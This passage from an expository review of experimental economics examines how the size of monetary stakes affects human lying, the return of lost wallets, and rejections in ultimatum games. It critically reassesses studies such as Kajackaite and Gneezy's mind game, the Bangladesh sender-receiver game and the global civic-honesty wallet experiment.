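In the basic die-roll task, lying seemed to double between $1 and $20 and then dropped at $50. Kajackaite and Gneezy checked for a steady rise or fall with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which uses the order of the prizes but not the distances between them. They found no significant trend, even when they left out the $50 group. At $50, they could not establish that anyone had lied, because honest reporting would produce results at least that far from the expected ones about 16 times in 100.

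In the basic mind game, the same test found a significant upward trend in lying (*p* = 0.034). The rate doubled from $1 to $5, fell at $20 and rose again at $50. Of the six comparisons between pairs of prizes, only $1 against $50 was significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.046). The two-player game had a stronger trend (*p* < 0.001), and almost all of the increase came between $5 and $20.

Participants also made more winning reports in the mind games at most prizes. After adjusting for the prize and other features, Kajackaite and Gneezy estimated the average difference at 14.7 percentage points. The unpaid typing did not significantly affect lying.

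"Incentives and Cheating" (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) concludes that earlier researchers had mistaken a mixture of two effects for a single one. A higher prize tempts more people to lie, but in an ordinary die-roll task it also makes them more afraid of being found out, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In the mind game, where lies can't be detected, that fear is gone, and people respond to the prize as they would if they had fixed lying costs.

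### Whether fear explains the difference

The evidence that the prize matters more in the mind game than in the die-roll task is weaker than it seems when a trend is significant in one and not in the other. Testing the claim requires comparing the two changes directly. Between $1 and $50, winning reports rose by 17 percentage points in the basic mind game and fell by 2 in the basic die-roll task. The difference of 19 points has a standard error of about 10.5, so it narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

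In the basic games, the evidence that fear changes the response to the prize also depends entirely on the $50 groups. Between $1 and $20, winning reports rose by nearly the same amount in the die-roll task (8 points) and the mind game (9 points).

Combining each basic game with its variation doubles each group to 150 people and makes the evidence much stronger. The changes from $1 to $50 then differ by about 21 points between the two games, with a standard error of about 7.6. But a participant in the two-player game who honestly reported "no" had to watch a stranger receive the prize, and Kajackaite and Gneezy had expected envy to increase lying there. Envy is likely to be stronger when the stranger receives $50 than when they receive $1, so some of the steep rise in that game may come from envy rather than the absence of fear.

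Much of the unevenness comes from the small groups. With 75 people, the margin of error on a lying rate in the mind game is about 13 percentage points either way, so the apparent dip at $20 may be chance. Kajackaite and Gneezy chose the group size to detect whether people lied at all, which is much easier than comparing lying at two prizes. They calculated that 75 people would give an 84 percent chance of detecting lying if 30 percent reported a win.

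The $50 result in the die-roll task deserves particular caution because the fear explanation relies on it so heavily. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that $50 made the lie look criminal, or made participants think the sum was large enough to justify catching liars, but they did not ask participants whether they felt this. They also suggest that institutions might reduce cheating by *raising* the incentive wherever people worry about exposure. A fall from 25 to 23 percent in winning reports is far too little evidence for such a policy.

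Another difficulty is that the mind game may reduce the lying cost as well as the fear of being found out. Someone who thinks of a 2 and then rolls a 4 can half persuade themselves that they had a 4 in mind all along, whereas someone who rolls a 4 and reports a 5 knows that the report is false. Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that such self-deception could increase lying in the mind game, but argue that it cannot explain why lying there rises with the prize.

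That reply holds only if the excuse is equally useful at every prize. On the self-image theory, the lying cost grows steeply because large lies are hard to excuse. A game that supplies an excuse could remove this steep rise, making people more responsive to money even if they had never feared exposure. A larger prize also gives people a stronger motive to misremember. Jiang found that the order of the steps in a mind game changes how much people cheat, even though no one could detect a lie in either order, which is some evidence for this explanation. The experiment in San Diego therefore cannot separate the fear of being found out by others from the difficulty of deceiving oneself.

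Kajackaite and Gneezy found one other pattern that might support the fear explanation. Men reported a win about 10 percentage points more often than women in the die-roll tasks, but only 6 points more often in the mind games, where the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that women, who take fewer risks on average in many experiments, may have been more deterred by the chance of getting caught. But the 4-point change in the gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

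Most people remained honest despite the increase in lying, whatever its cause. At $50 in the basic mind game, about 61 percent of those who had lost still reported a loss, although a one-word lie would have earned them $50 and no one could have proved they lied. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that some people may have a lying cost above $50, that others may be unwilling to lie for any sum, or that there may be some further worry the researchers did not identify. Fear of exposure may help explain why the curve is flat, but it cannot be the main reason these participants told the truth.

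### Coin flips over the telephone

Kajackaite and Gneezy note that an earlier study is hard to reconcile with theirs. In *Representative evidence on lying costs*, Abeler, Becker and Falk (2014) telephoned a representative sample of the German population at home and asked them to toss a coin. One side won €15 and the other won nothing. Participants knew the interviewer could not see the toss, so a lie was as safe from detection as in the mind game.

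Only about 44 percent of the 658 people who made a single toss reported the winning side, when honest reports should have averaged 50 percent. A fair coin would produce a share that low only about twice in a thousand attempts, so a few people probably won and said they had lost. They may have wanted to avoid any suspicion of lying to the interviewer, or to avoid the trouble of collecting the money. Some losers may still have lied, but there must have been fewer of them than winners who said they had lost, unless the number of real wins happened to be well below half.

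About 29 percent of the losers in San Diego lied for $20 in the basic mind game, while the German telephone study found no sign of lying overall for a similar sum, €15. Making a lie undetectable therefore does not by itself make people lie. Most of the Germans must have had a reason for honesty other than fear of being caught, whether a lying cost or concern about the interviewer's opinion.

The two groups of participants were very different, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Students' standardized reports are about 0.10 higher than other people's in the combined studies, about a third of the difference here. People might also take a call at home more seriously than a game in a laboratory where students come to earn money. The coin toss also gave callers no number to remember vaguely, so those who lied had less room for self-deception.

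Abeler, Becker and Falk ran further experiments in the laboratory and concluded that the method of communication, in this case the telephone, did not explain their result. Conrads and Lotz (2015) asked people to report repeated coin flips face to face, by telephone in a laboratory, or on a web form either in the laboratory or at home, and found dishonesty in all four conditions.

The German study provides evidence of a substantial lying cost in the general population, but little evidence of how that cost changes as the prize grows. Someone with a fixed lying cost of €20 would stay honest in this study, as would someone whose cost is 120 percent of the gain. If the gain were €1,000, only the person with the fixed cost would lie.

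### Being honest and looking honest

People who care about their reputation may behave honestly even when nobody can catch them, because others can still suspect them. Abeler and colleagues formalised a wide range of explanations for honesty, identified where their predictions differed and ran new experiments to choose between them. Their results favoured a combination of wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest.

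The wish to be honest is a lying cost, so its effect at higher stakes depends on whether that cost grows with the gain. The effect of the wish to look honest depends on what an observer would infer from a report. Suppose people report a die roll, only a 5 pays, and one in ten of those who roll another number lies to get the money. A third of the people who report a 5 are then liars, so even someone who did roll a 5 comes under some suspicion. If half of those who roll another number lie, the share of liars among people reporting a 5 rises to 71 percent. If all of them lie, it reaches its maximum of 83 percent.

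This inference can slow the growth of lying. As a larger prize tempts more people to claim a win, each claim becomes less believable and so less attractive to anyone who cares about looking honest. But if a person would give up at most a fixed amount, say $30, to avoid being thought a liar, a large enough prize will outweigh the suspicion.

Khalmetski and Sliwka (2019), in *Disguising Lies*, combine a fixed lying cost with a dislike of being thought a liar. They show that people with low lying costs may spread their false reports over several high numbers. If they all claimed the maximum, that claim would look too suspicious, so some accept a little less money to be more believable. This offers an explanation for the partial lies in Zurich without self-deception.

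If its costs stay fixed as payoffs grow, such a model implies that higher stakes will produce more lying and fewer partial lies. In an ordinary experiment, someone who claims the second-highest payoff instead of the highest might give up $1, a reasonable sacrifice for looking honest. If every payoff were 100 times larger, they would give up $100. However, Abeler and colleagues' collection contained partial lies at all the prize levels they compared, although those prizes were small.

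*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) also combines a lying cost with a concern for reputation, but lets the cost depend on the size of the lie. The paper measures size in several ways, including the extra money the lie earns and the distance between the true and reported numbers. The effect of higher stakes depends on which measure matters to the person. If a person dislikes exaggerating a 2 into a 6 because the numbers are far apart, paying more per point leaves the lying cost unchanged, and lying should rise. If the person dislikes receiving undeserved money, the lying cost grows with the payments, and lying may stay flat or fall.

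Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in disguise – A theoretical analysis of cheating*, offer a model that can produce a flat curve without any lying cost in the ordinary sense. They assume that a person suffers in proportion to the amount by which others think he has cheated. In simplified form,

satisfaction = payoff claimed − *θ* × amount others think the person gained by cheating,

where *θ* measures how much the person cares about this. Suppose that *θ* is 1.5, and that observers suspect someone who claims $5 of having cheated by $2 on average, and someone who claims $4 of having cheated by $1. Claiming $5 gives a satisfaction of 2, and claiming $4 gives 2.5, so the person claims $4. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the suspected amounts are ten times larger too. The choice is then between 20 and 25, and the person still makes the partial lie.

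In this model, multiplying every payoff by the same number therefore leaves the share of liars and the mix of full and partial lies unchanged, whether the stake is $5 or $5,000. This prediction agrees well with the die-roll evidence at ordinary stakes, but for very large sums it depends on the assumption that the discomfort keeps growing in proportion to the money.

The mind game results are hard to explain only by participants' concern about what observers infer. An experimenter who sees only the report learns equally little in the die-roll task and the mind game, so people with only that concern should behave the same way in both. But participants in San Diego lied more in the mind game, even though this made a winning claim there more suspicious. At $50, about two-thirds of the winners in the basic mind game were probably lying, compared with about a quarter in the die-roll task. Participants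 must have worried that someone might discover their actual roll in the die-roll task, or found lying easier to excuse in the mind game, or both.

### Later tests of observation

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel tested the role of observation by comparing reports that the experimenter could later check with reports that nobody could check. More participants told partial lies when checking was impossible. People trying to look honest would be expected to do this, because a modest false claim can hide a lie only if the experimenter does not know the true number. If the experimenter will see that number, a liar may as well claim the maximum.

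*Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) reports a similar comparison online. In one experiment, participants saw a random draw on their own screens, so they could reasonably assume the computer had recorded it. In the other, they thought of a colour and then drew one from ten boxes marked with question marks, so the computer could not record whether the two matched. Observation had a particularly strong effect on lying. The author also found that differences between experimental conditions are more likely to go undetected in observed games, which is a reason for caution about online studies that raise the prize and find no change. The contrast is sharper than the one in San Diego, though, because people rolling a real die in private have much less reason to think anyone is recording the result.

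Participants could also be observed in the laboratory experiment where lying fell at very high payoffs. They clicked on numbered boxes for 20 rounds, and the computer recorded the true number each time. The share of people who never lied rose from 36 percent at the low payoffs to 48 percent at the very high ones. The researchers had promised that no one could link the decisions to a name, so any fear must have been of something vaguer than personal punishment. Their explanation includes both shame at being observed and guilt that grows with the sum, but they ran no unobserved version to separate the two. *Externalities, stakes, and lying* (Gneezy and Kajackaite, 2020) also used a game in which liars know that the experimenter will find out, and varied both the stakes and the harm to others.

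The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to a small or large prize and to an observed or unobserved game. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two games in how prize size affects lying, researchers would need about 650 people in each of the four groups, almost nine times as many as Kajackaite and Gneezy had.

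## Lies and lost property that cost another person money

Liars in a die-roll task take money from a research budget, but liars in a sender-receiver game take it from another participant, and people who keep a lost wallet take it from its owner. When another person bears the loss, raising the stakes usually increases both the temptation and the harm. If people care about the harm, a larger sum could make them less or more honest, depending on whether the added temptation or the added harm matters more to them.

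### Separating the gain from the harm

In *Deception* (2005), Gneezy varied the sender's gain and the receiver's loss separately. He ran three versions of the sender-receiver game with 75 senders in each. Other participants acted as dictators, choosing between the same outcomes without sending a message. The table lists the sender's or dictator's payoff first.

| Honest outcome | Outcome of a believed lie | Gain from lying | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose the selfish outcome |
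|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

With the gain held at $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 halved the share of liars. With the loss held at $10, raising the gain from $1 to $10 tripled it. Simply raising the stakes increases both amounts at once. When both rose from $1 to $10, lying rose by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so the evidence for this combined effect is weaker than for either separate effect.

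Gneezy's *Deception* doesn't show whether concern for the victim fades as the liar's gain grows, because Gneezy did not test a version in which the sender gained $10 and the receiver lost only $1. Senders who could gain $10 may have cared less about the receiver's loss, or they may have cared just as much and found the money more attractive. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that concern fades, as in *Information Asymmetry and Deception*.

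Gneezy used a dictator game to measure how much of the senders' honesty was simply kindness. About 80 percent of receivers followed the sender's advice, so he carried out each dictator's choice with 80 percent probability to make the two games comparable. If senders had cared only about the payoffs, they would have lied as often as dictators chose the selfish outcome. They lied far less often in all three versions, so many of them must have disliked lying itself.

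Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you*, proposed that some people never lie and the others lie whenever they prefer the outcome that a lie would bring. Dividing the share of liars by the share of selfish dictators gives 55, 40 and 57 percent for the three versions, so roughly half of those who wanted the selfish outcome seem to have been willing to lie for it. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject this explanation, although that does not prove it right. If it is right, higher stakes will never make the first group lie and can only change which outcome the second group prefers.

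Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argued instead that senders feel guilty about letting the receiver down. Suppose the receiver expected the better payoff, and the sender feels each dollar of the receiver's disappointment as a loss of 40 cents. The sender would lie to gain $1 if it cost the receiver $1, but not if it cost the receiver $10, because the guilt would then be equivalent to losing $4. If both amounts were $10, the sender would lie.

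Multiplying the gain and the loss by the same number never changes this sender's decision, because the guilt grows in proportion to the gain. A fixed aversion to lying, by contrast, would matter less as the sums grew. An experiment that multiplies everyone's payoffs by a large number can therefore help distinguish the two.

### A victim in Berlin

Gneezy and Kajackaite tested whether having a victim affects lying when the liar does not have to persuade anyone. In Berlin in 2018 and 2019, they asked 600 people to open one of ten boxes on a screen and report the number inside, from 1 to 10. At low stakes, participants earned that number of euros. Half of them played alone. Each of the others had a passive partner who earned €11 minus the reported number, so every euro gained by lying cost the partner a euro. At high stakes, all payoffs were five times larger, with a maximum of €50.

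| | Low stakes, no victim | Low stakes, victim | High stakes, no victim | High stakes, victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who reported | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average report | 7.78 | 7.05 | 7.50 | 7.34 |
| Falsely claimed a 10 | 30% | 14% | 22% | 17% |
| Exaggerated by less | 11% | 22.5% | 18% | 21% |
| Reported too low a number | 1% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

At the low stakes, having a victim barely changed the share of people who lied but made their lies smaller. Ten people with a partner gave up money by reporting a lower number than they had seen. All of them had drawn a 7 or higher, so they apparently wanted to share their good luck.

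At the high stakes, no difference between playing alone and having a partner was statistically significant. Gneezy and Kajackaite concluded that harm to another person reduces lying only while the stakes are low. The evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. Having a victim reduced full lies by 16 percentage points at the low stakes and by 5 at the high stakes. The 11-point gap between these effects has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance.

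The people with a partner also did not lie much more when the stakes rose, with full lies going from 14 to 17 percent. The two groups became more alike mainly because full lies fell from 30 to 22 percent among the people who played alone, but neither group's change was significant.

Envy of the other player might have encouraged lying in the San Diego mind games. In Berlin, people who drew a low number did not lie more often when a partner stood to earn more than they did, at either level of stakes, which suggests that envy did not drive lying there. Envy may still have played a part in San Diego, where an honest report gave the whole prize to the other person.

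*The moral cost of lying* (2020) examined lies that spread the harm over several people. Participants earned income from a task and decided how much of it to declare. The experimenters deducted a percentage of the declared income and shared the proceeds among groups of four. If the deduction is 20 percent and the group shares it equally, someone who hides $10 avoids paying $2 but loses 50 cents of their own share, and so gains $1.50 overall, while the other three lose 50 cents each. More than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, Russia and Chile made over 10,000 such decisions, and neither the frequency nor the size of their lies depended on how much lying paid. The sums were modest, though, as in the Berlin experiment.

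### Months of income in Bangladesh

Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim (2017), in *Large Stakes and Little Honesty*, ran the sender-receiver game with sums that were very large for the players. They recruited 428 adults, half senders and half receivers, from 18 villages outside Dhaka, Bangladesh. They invited households spaced at regular intervals through each village, and someone came from every invited household. This avoids a common weakness of laboratory studies, which usually rely on volunteers.

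Each session took place in two villages at once, with senders in one and receivers in the other, and the researchers passed information between them by mobile phone. Senders circled their message in a private booth and put it in a sealed box. They knew the receivers would never learn who had sent the message or whether it was true.

In one option, the sender and receiver each got 50 taka. In the other, they got 60 and 40, 90 and 10, or 100 and nothing, depending on the version. For the high stakes, the researchers multiplied the payoffs in the last two versions by 100. This raised the pair's total from 100 taka ($1.22), a little more than a day's income per person, to 10,000 taka, about six months' income.

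| Payoffs after a believed lie, at the ordinary stakes | True messages, ordinary stakes | True messages, payoffs 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for the sender, 40 for the receiver | 71% of 31 senders | Not tested |
| 90 for the sender, 10 for the receiver | 80% of 30 | 60% of 15 |
| 100 for the sender, nothing for the receiver | 47% of 30 | 33% of 15 |
| All versions | 66% of 91 | 47% of 30 |

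The sender could not gain the full six months' income by lying. A sender who told the truth and was believed earned 5,000 taka, so a successful lie added 4,000 or 5,000 taka, which is 2.4 to 3 months' income per person. These figures count income per household member, including members who did not work. For the average household, 5,000 taka was a little under two-thirds of a month's total income.

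Lying was also a gamble, because a receiver who distrusted the message could choose the other option. Senders at the high stakes expected 72 percent of receivers to follow their advice. By that estimate, a lie raised the chance of the better payoff from 28 to 72 percent and was worth about 1,800 to 2,200 taka on average, slightly more than one person's monthly income. That is still far more than the stakes in the dice and coin experiments.

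Across all versions, the share of true messages fell from 66 to 47 percent, or 19 percentage points. Leibbrandt and colleagues describe this as a 30 percent fall in honesty, which is roughly the drop relative to the original 66 percent.

### How much the Bangladesh result can support

The evidence for that fall is limited. Only 30 people sent messages at the high stakes, in four sessions, and 14 of them told the truth. If three more had done so, the rate would have been 57 percent and most of the gap would have disappeared.

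The comparison of 66 with 47 percent also includes the version that paid 60 and 40, which had no high-stakes counterpart. Without it, the fall is 17 points. Comparing each remaining version with its own counterpart gives falls of 20 points (*p* = 0.08) and 13 points (*p* = 0.2), neither significant at the usual 5 percent level.

All these tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only a fall in honesty. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the *p*-values, including the 0.03 that Leibbrandt and colleagues report for the overall comparison. A one-tailed test is reasonable only if a rise in honesty would be of no interest, and the wallet returns show that larger sums can make people more honest. For the two matched versions combined, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 38 points to a rise of about 5.

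By chance, the high-stakes group had more men: 53 percent of senders, compared with 33 percent at the ordinary stakes. Men were about 24 percentage points less likely to send a true message, so this imbalance could account for roughly 5 of the 19 points.

Leibbrandt and colleagues also ran regressions comparing people within the same village, some of which adjusted for sex, income and other characteristics. These showed a larger fall, of about 33 points, which was significant at the 1 percent level. However, standard errors from this kind of regression are often too small when there are only four high-stakes sessions. The estimates also varied a great deal. For the version paying 90 and 10, the regressions gave falls of 48 to 60 points, compared with a simple difference of 20.

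The effect of small payoff changes is another reason for caution. At the ordinary stakes, true messages fell by 33 points when the sender's share after a lie rose from 90 taka to 100. This added only 10 taka to both the gain and the harm, yet it seems to have mattered more than multiplying all the payoffs by 100. Senders may have seen leaving the receiver with nothing as a different kind of choice, though one would expect that to make them more honest. Some of the difference was probably due to chance.

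Even so, a fall in honesty is more likely than no change or a rise. Both matched comparisons suggest a fall, as do the randomized sender-receiver experiments with smaller prizes. Stakes also affected behaviour in a trust game in rural Bangladesh, where people sent a smaller proportion of larger sums (Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud, 2005, *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*).

### What the senders believed

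Leibbrandt and colleagues wanted to identify senders who might have told the truth in order to mislead, so they asked senders how many receivers would follow the advice and paid them for accurate guesses. They classed truthful senders who expected more than half of the receivers to follow it as benevolent, and the rest as sophisticated.

Benevolent truth-tellers, who expected the receiver to believe them, made up 47 percent of senders at the ordinary stakes and 30 percent, or about 9 of 30, at the high stakes. The share of sophisticated truth-tellers, who expected not to be believed, hardly changed. This suggests that true messages became less common because people gave up honesty that would have cost them money. The researchers correctly state that almost half of the high-stakes senders refrained from lying, but about five of those truthful senders may have been trying to mislead.

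Those nine people are nevertheless hard to explain if everyone has a small, fixed aversion to lying. A sender willing to give up at most 500 taka to avoid lying would stay honest for a gain of 40 or 50 taka, but rarely for 4,000 or 5,000. Some people must have been willing to give up a very large sum to avoid lying, or felt guilt that grew with the receiver's loss, or refused to lie for any amount. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because the sender's gain and the receiver's loss grew together.

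Receivers expected larger stakes to make senders more honest. They thought 65 percent of messages were true at high stakes, compared with 45 percent at ordinary stakes. Yet only 43 percent of receivers followed the advice at high stakes, compared with 56 percent at ordinary stakes, a difference that could be due to chance. If senders had known how few receivers would follow their advice, they would have had no financial reason to lie.

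In another set of sessions at the ordinary stakes, senders could choose to say nothing, and 18 percent did. The share of true messages fell to 47 percent, while the share of false ones stayed at about 34 percent. Many people who were truthful when they had to speak apparently cared more about avoiding a lie than about informing the receiver. Leibbrandt and colleagues did not offer silence at the high stakes, so some of the truthful messages there may also have come from people who would have preferred to say nothing.

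*Large stakes and little honesty* (Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim, 2018), the version published in *Economics Letters*, has the same main conclusion. According to its abstract, false recommendations were more likely at very large stakes, but almost half of the senders still did not lie. The abstract no longer mentions the option of silence.

### Wallets with and without money

The largest field experiment on the subject found the opposite. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet outside, asked an employee at the counter to take care of it, and left without giving a name.

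The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see the contents without opening them. Each contained a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for purchasing power. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country had a statistically significant decrease. The increase was about the same size in countries where employees reported many of the empty wallets as in countries where they reported few.

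In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also handed in wallets with $94.15. Across the three countries, reporting rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15. The 72 percent is not comparable with the 40-country averages, because people in these three countries reported more wallets than average whatever the wallets held.

Most people whom Cohn and colleagues asked did not expect this result. A sample of 299 non-experts predicted reporting rates in the United States of 73, 65 and 55 percent for the three amounts. Academic economists expected almost no change, predicting 69, 69 and 66 percent. Even among the economists, only 29 percent predicted that reporting would rise with the money.

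### Why people returned the fuller wallets

Cohn and colleagues explain the result by combining concern for the owner with a dislike of feeling like a thief. In simplified form, a person reports the wallet when

*a*(*v* + *m*) + *t*(*m*) > *m* + *e*.

Here *m* is the money in the wallet, *v* is the value of the key and other contents to the owner, *e* is the effort of writing to the owner, *a* is how much the finder cares about each dollar the owner loses, and *t*(*m*) is the discomfort of feeling like a thief. Most people care less about a stranger's dollar than about their own, so *a* is below 1 and concern for the owner alone cannot outweigh the temptation of an extra dollar. If *a* is 0.3, more money makes the finder more honest only if each additional dollar adds more than 70 cents' worth of discomfort.

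To test whether people cared about the owner, the researchers left the key out of some of the wallets containing $13.45 in the same three countries. A key is valuable only to its owner, so including one increases the harm of keeping the wallet without increasing the temptation. People reported wallets with a key about 9 percentage points more often.

The evidence about feeling like a thief comes from surveys in the three countries, in which respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much failing to return a wallet would feel like stealing. The ratings rose with the amount of money, but adding a key made no reliable difference. This fits the theory, although the respondents were imagining the situation and were not the people who had received the wallets.

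Fear of punishment appears to explain little of the effect of money, which did not depend noticeably on whether other people were present, whether the building had security cameras, or, in the United States, how strict the state's lost-property laws were. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning more money, and when the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98 percent of the money was still there. But the people who received the wallets were at work and had just accepted them from a stranger. Even without a camera, some may have worried that an owner who had lost $94 would come looking for it and complain to their employer.

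The largest sum, $94, was also modest. An American on the federal minimum wage would earn it in about 13 hours, and many of the employees probably earned more than the minimum wage. The experiment shows that people can become more likely to return lost property as its value rises from nothing to a day or two of low pay, but it provides no evidence about a wallet containing several months' pay.

### Emails as a measure of honesty

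An employee who never writes to the owner may have put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to return, rather than stolen it. China had the lowest reporting rate of the 40 countries, and critics objected that the researchers had mistaken a difference in customs for a difference in honesty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China but counted recovered wallets as well as emails. A Chinese news article, NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底*, gives the results for 500 locations in ten cities. Employees emailed only 27.4 percent of the owners, but the researchers recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets. At least half of the wallets were therefore recovered even though nobody had emailed about them.

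According to NetEase, three of the original researchers wrote to the journal accepting the main finding but disputing the further claim that keeping wallets safe expressed collectivist values. They attributed that claim to an error in the regressions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Tannenbaum et al*.

The dispute affects comparisons between countries more than comparisons between amounts of money, since Cohn and colleagues used the same measure for full and empty wallets within each country. But money may have influenced what employees did with wallets they did not intend to steal. An employee might leave an empty wallet in a drawer but write to the owner of one containing cash, because that loss seemed more serious. Reporting would then rise with the amount of money even if thefts did not change. The experiment in China does not establish how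 much of the original increase came from this kind of diligence.

The motives may also vary between countries. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025), Hung, Yiu and colleagues found that the psychology behind reporting a wallet in China differed somewhat from the original explanation.

### Why larger sums had opposite effects

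The cash in a lost wallet already belongs to someone, and most people consider keeping it stealing. In the Bangladeshi game, by contrast, the money came from researchers, the receiver never learned what the other option would have paid, and the instructions presented a false message as one of two permitted choices. A sender could regard lying as a way of playing the game and would then find it hard to feel like a thief, so larger payoffs might make lying much more tempting but only a little more uncomfortable.

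Responsibility also differs, because someone who keeps a wallet causes the whole loss, while the sender's lie had an effect only if the receiver chose to follow it.

Effort also contributes to the difference in results. In Bangladesh, sending a true message took the same effort as sending a false one, so the only reason to lie was to gain from it. Returning a wallet took time, and people who ignored an empty one gained only by avoiding the trouble. Money in the wallet tempted people to keep it, but also gave them a better reason to make the effort to return it.

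The same kind of person could even produce both results, depending on how much money is at stake. Suppose someone feels discomfort equivalent to losing $1.50 for every dollar they take, up to a limit of $200, and finds the effort of contacting an owner as unpleasant as losing $5. Leaving aside concern for the owner, this person would ignore an empty wallet but return one containing $13.45 or $94.15. They would keep a wallet containing $1,000, because the money would far outweigh the maximum $200 of discomfort.

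It is unknown whether the discomfort has such a limit. The survey ratings of how much it feels like stealing stop at 10, so they cannot show whether the feeling grows in proportion to the money when the sums are large.

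## Offers and rejections in high-stakes ultimatum games

A responder who rejects a fifth of a year's income in an ultimatum game gives up more than two months' pay. Rejections should disappear as the sum grows if no one would give up more than a few dollars to punish a selfish stranger, but they may continue at any stake if low offers become more insulting as the sum grows.

A larger sum makes generosity more expensive for the proposer but also gives them more to lose from a rejection. Offers could therefore stay the same even if responders became much more willing to accept low ones.

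### A threshold that does not depend on the sum

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, published in 1999, is a useful benchmark because it predicts that raising the sum will not change which percentages responders accept. In the model, people want money but dislike having less than the other player. Suppose the proposer offers a share *s* of a sum *P*. The responder would receive *sP* and the proposer (1 − *s*)*P*, which would leave the responder behind by (1 − 2*s*)*P*. If *a* measures how much the responder dislikes each dollar of that gap, accepting the offer gives a satisfaction of

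*sP* − *a*(1 − 2*s*)*P*.

Rejecting it gives zero, because both players end up with nothing and neither is behind. The responder therefore accepts when *sP* is at least *a*(1 − 2*s*)*P*. The sum *P* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 1, the lowest acceptable share is one third, whether the players are dividing $10 or $10 million. It is 20 percent with *a* = 1/3 and 40 percent with *a* = 2. The threshold approaches one half as *a* grows but never reaches it.

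If responders reject the same percentage offer less often at higher stakes, that counts against this model's assumption that a gap 100 times larger feels 100 times worse. The discomfort of a given percentage gap might instead grow with the square root of the sum, so that it feels 10 times worse when the sum is 100 times larger. The table compares two imaginary responders who both have *a* = 1 when the sum is $10.

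| Sum to divide | Lowest acceptable offer if discomfort grows in proportion | Lowest acceptable offer if discomfort grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 33% ($3.33) | 33% ($3.33) |
| $100 | 33% ($33) | 19% ($19) |
| $1,000 | 33% ($333) | 8% ($83) |
| $10,000 | 33% ($3,333) | 3% ($297) |

The responder in the last column demands more dollars as the sum grows, but a smaller share of it.

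Other theorists expected rejections to fall as stakes grew. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* describes an argument by Telser, who treated fairness as a good that people buy less of when its price rises. Rejecting the same percentage offer costs more when the sum is larger, but the ratio of the two players' losses stays the same. At any stake, a responder who rejects a 20 percent offer takes $4 from the proposer for every $1 given up. If rejections fall, people must be unwilling to increase their spending on punishment in proportion to the sum.

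### Rejections at up to three months' spending

Hoffman and colleagues compared stakes of $10 and $100 in the United States, where $100 was about 24 hours' pay at the $4.25 federal minimum wage then in force. Offers did not differ significantly between the two stakes. *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (Slonim and Roth, 1998) reports that when proposers were chosen at random, responders rejected 3 of 24 offers at $10 and 5 of 27 at $100. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that rejections became less common as the stakes rose. Cameron objected that this conclusion depended on one fewer rejection at $100 and ignored how generous the offers were.

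Slonim and Roth collected more data in Slovakia by having each person play ten rounds in the same role, each time with a different anonymous partner. The largest sum, 1,500 crowns, was a little over a quarter of the average monthly wage.

| | 60 crowns | 300 crowns | 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in hours of wages | 2.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Responders | 24 | 33 | 25 |
| Offers over ten rounds | 240 | 330 | 250 |
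| Share of all offers rejected | 17.1% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Share rejected among offers below half | 25.6% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Share rejected among offers of 40 to 44.5 percent | 23.7% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

The first round alone showed no sign of this trend. Responders rejected 3 of 14 offers below half at the lowest stake, 1 of 20 at the middle one and 4 of 15 at the highest. Slonim and Roth found a significant decline only when they used all ten rounds and adjusted for the percentage offered. The extra rounds made their estimates more precise, though ten decisions by one person provide less information than single decisions by ten people.

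The Slovak decline is only modest evidence against the inequality-aversion model. Much of it came from offers above 40 percent, which, under the model, only people with *a* above 2 should reject. Some people may have rejected offers at 60 crowns carelessly or to see what would happen, since turning down 42 percent of that sum cost them about an hour's wages. The same rejection at 1,500 crowns cost 26 hours' wages, so people would probably think harder before making it. The rejection rate could therefore fall even if nobody's view of what was fair changed.

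In 1994, Cameron raised the sum much further with students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Three groups first played for 5,000 rupiah, about two days' spending for the average participant. They then played a second round with a different partner for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000 rupiah. They had not known in advance that the sum might rise. A fourth group played both rounds for imaginary money.

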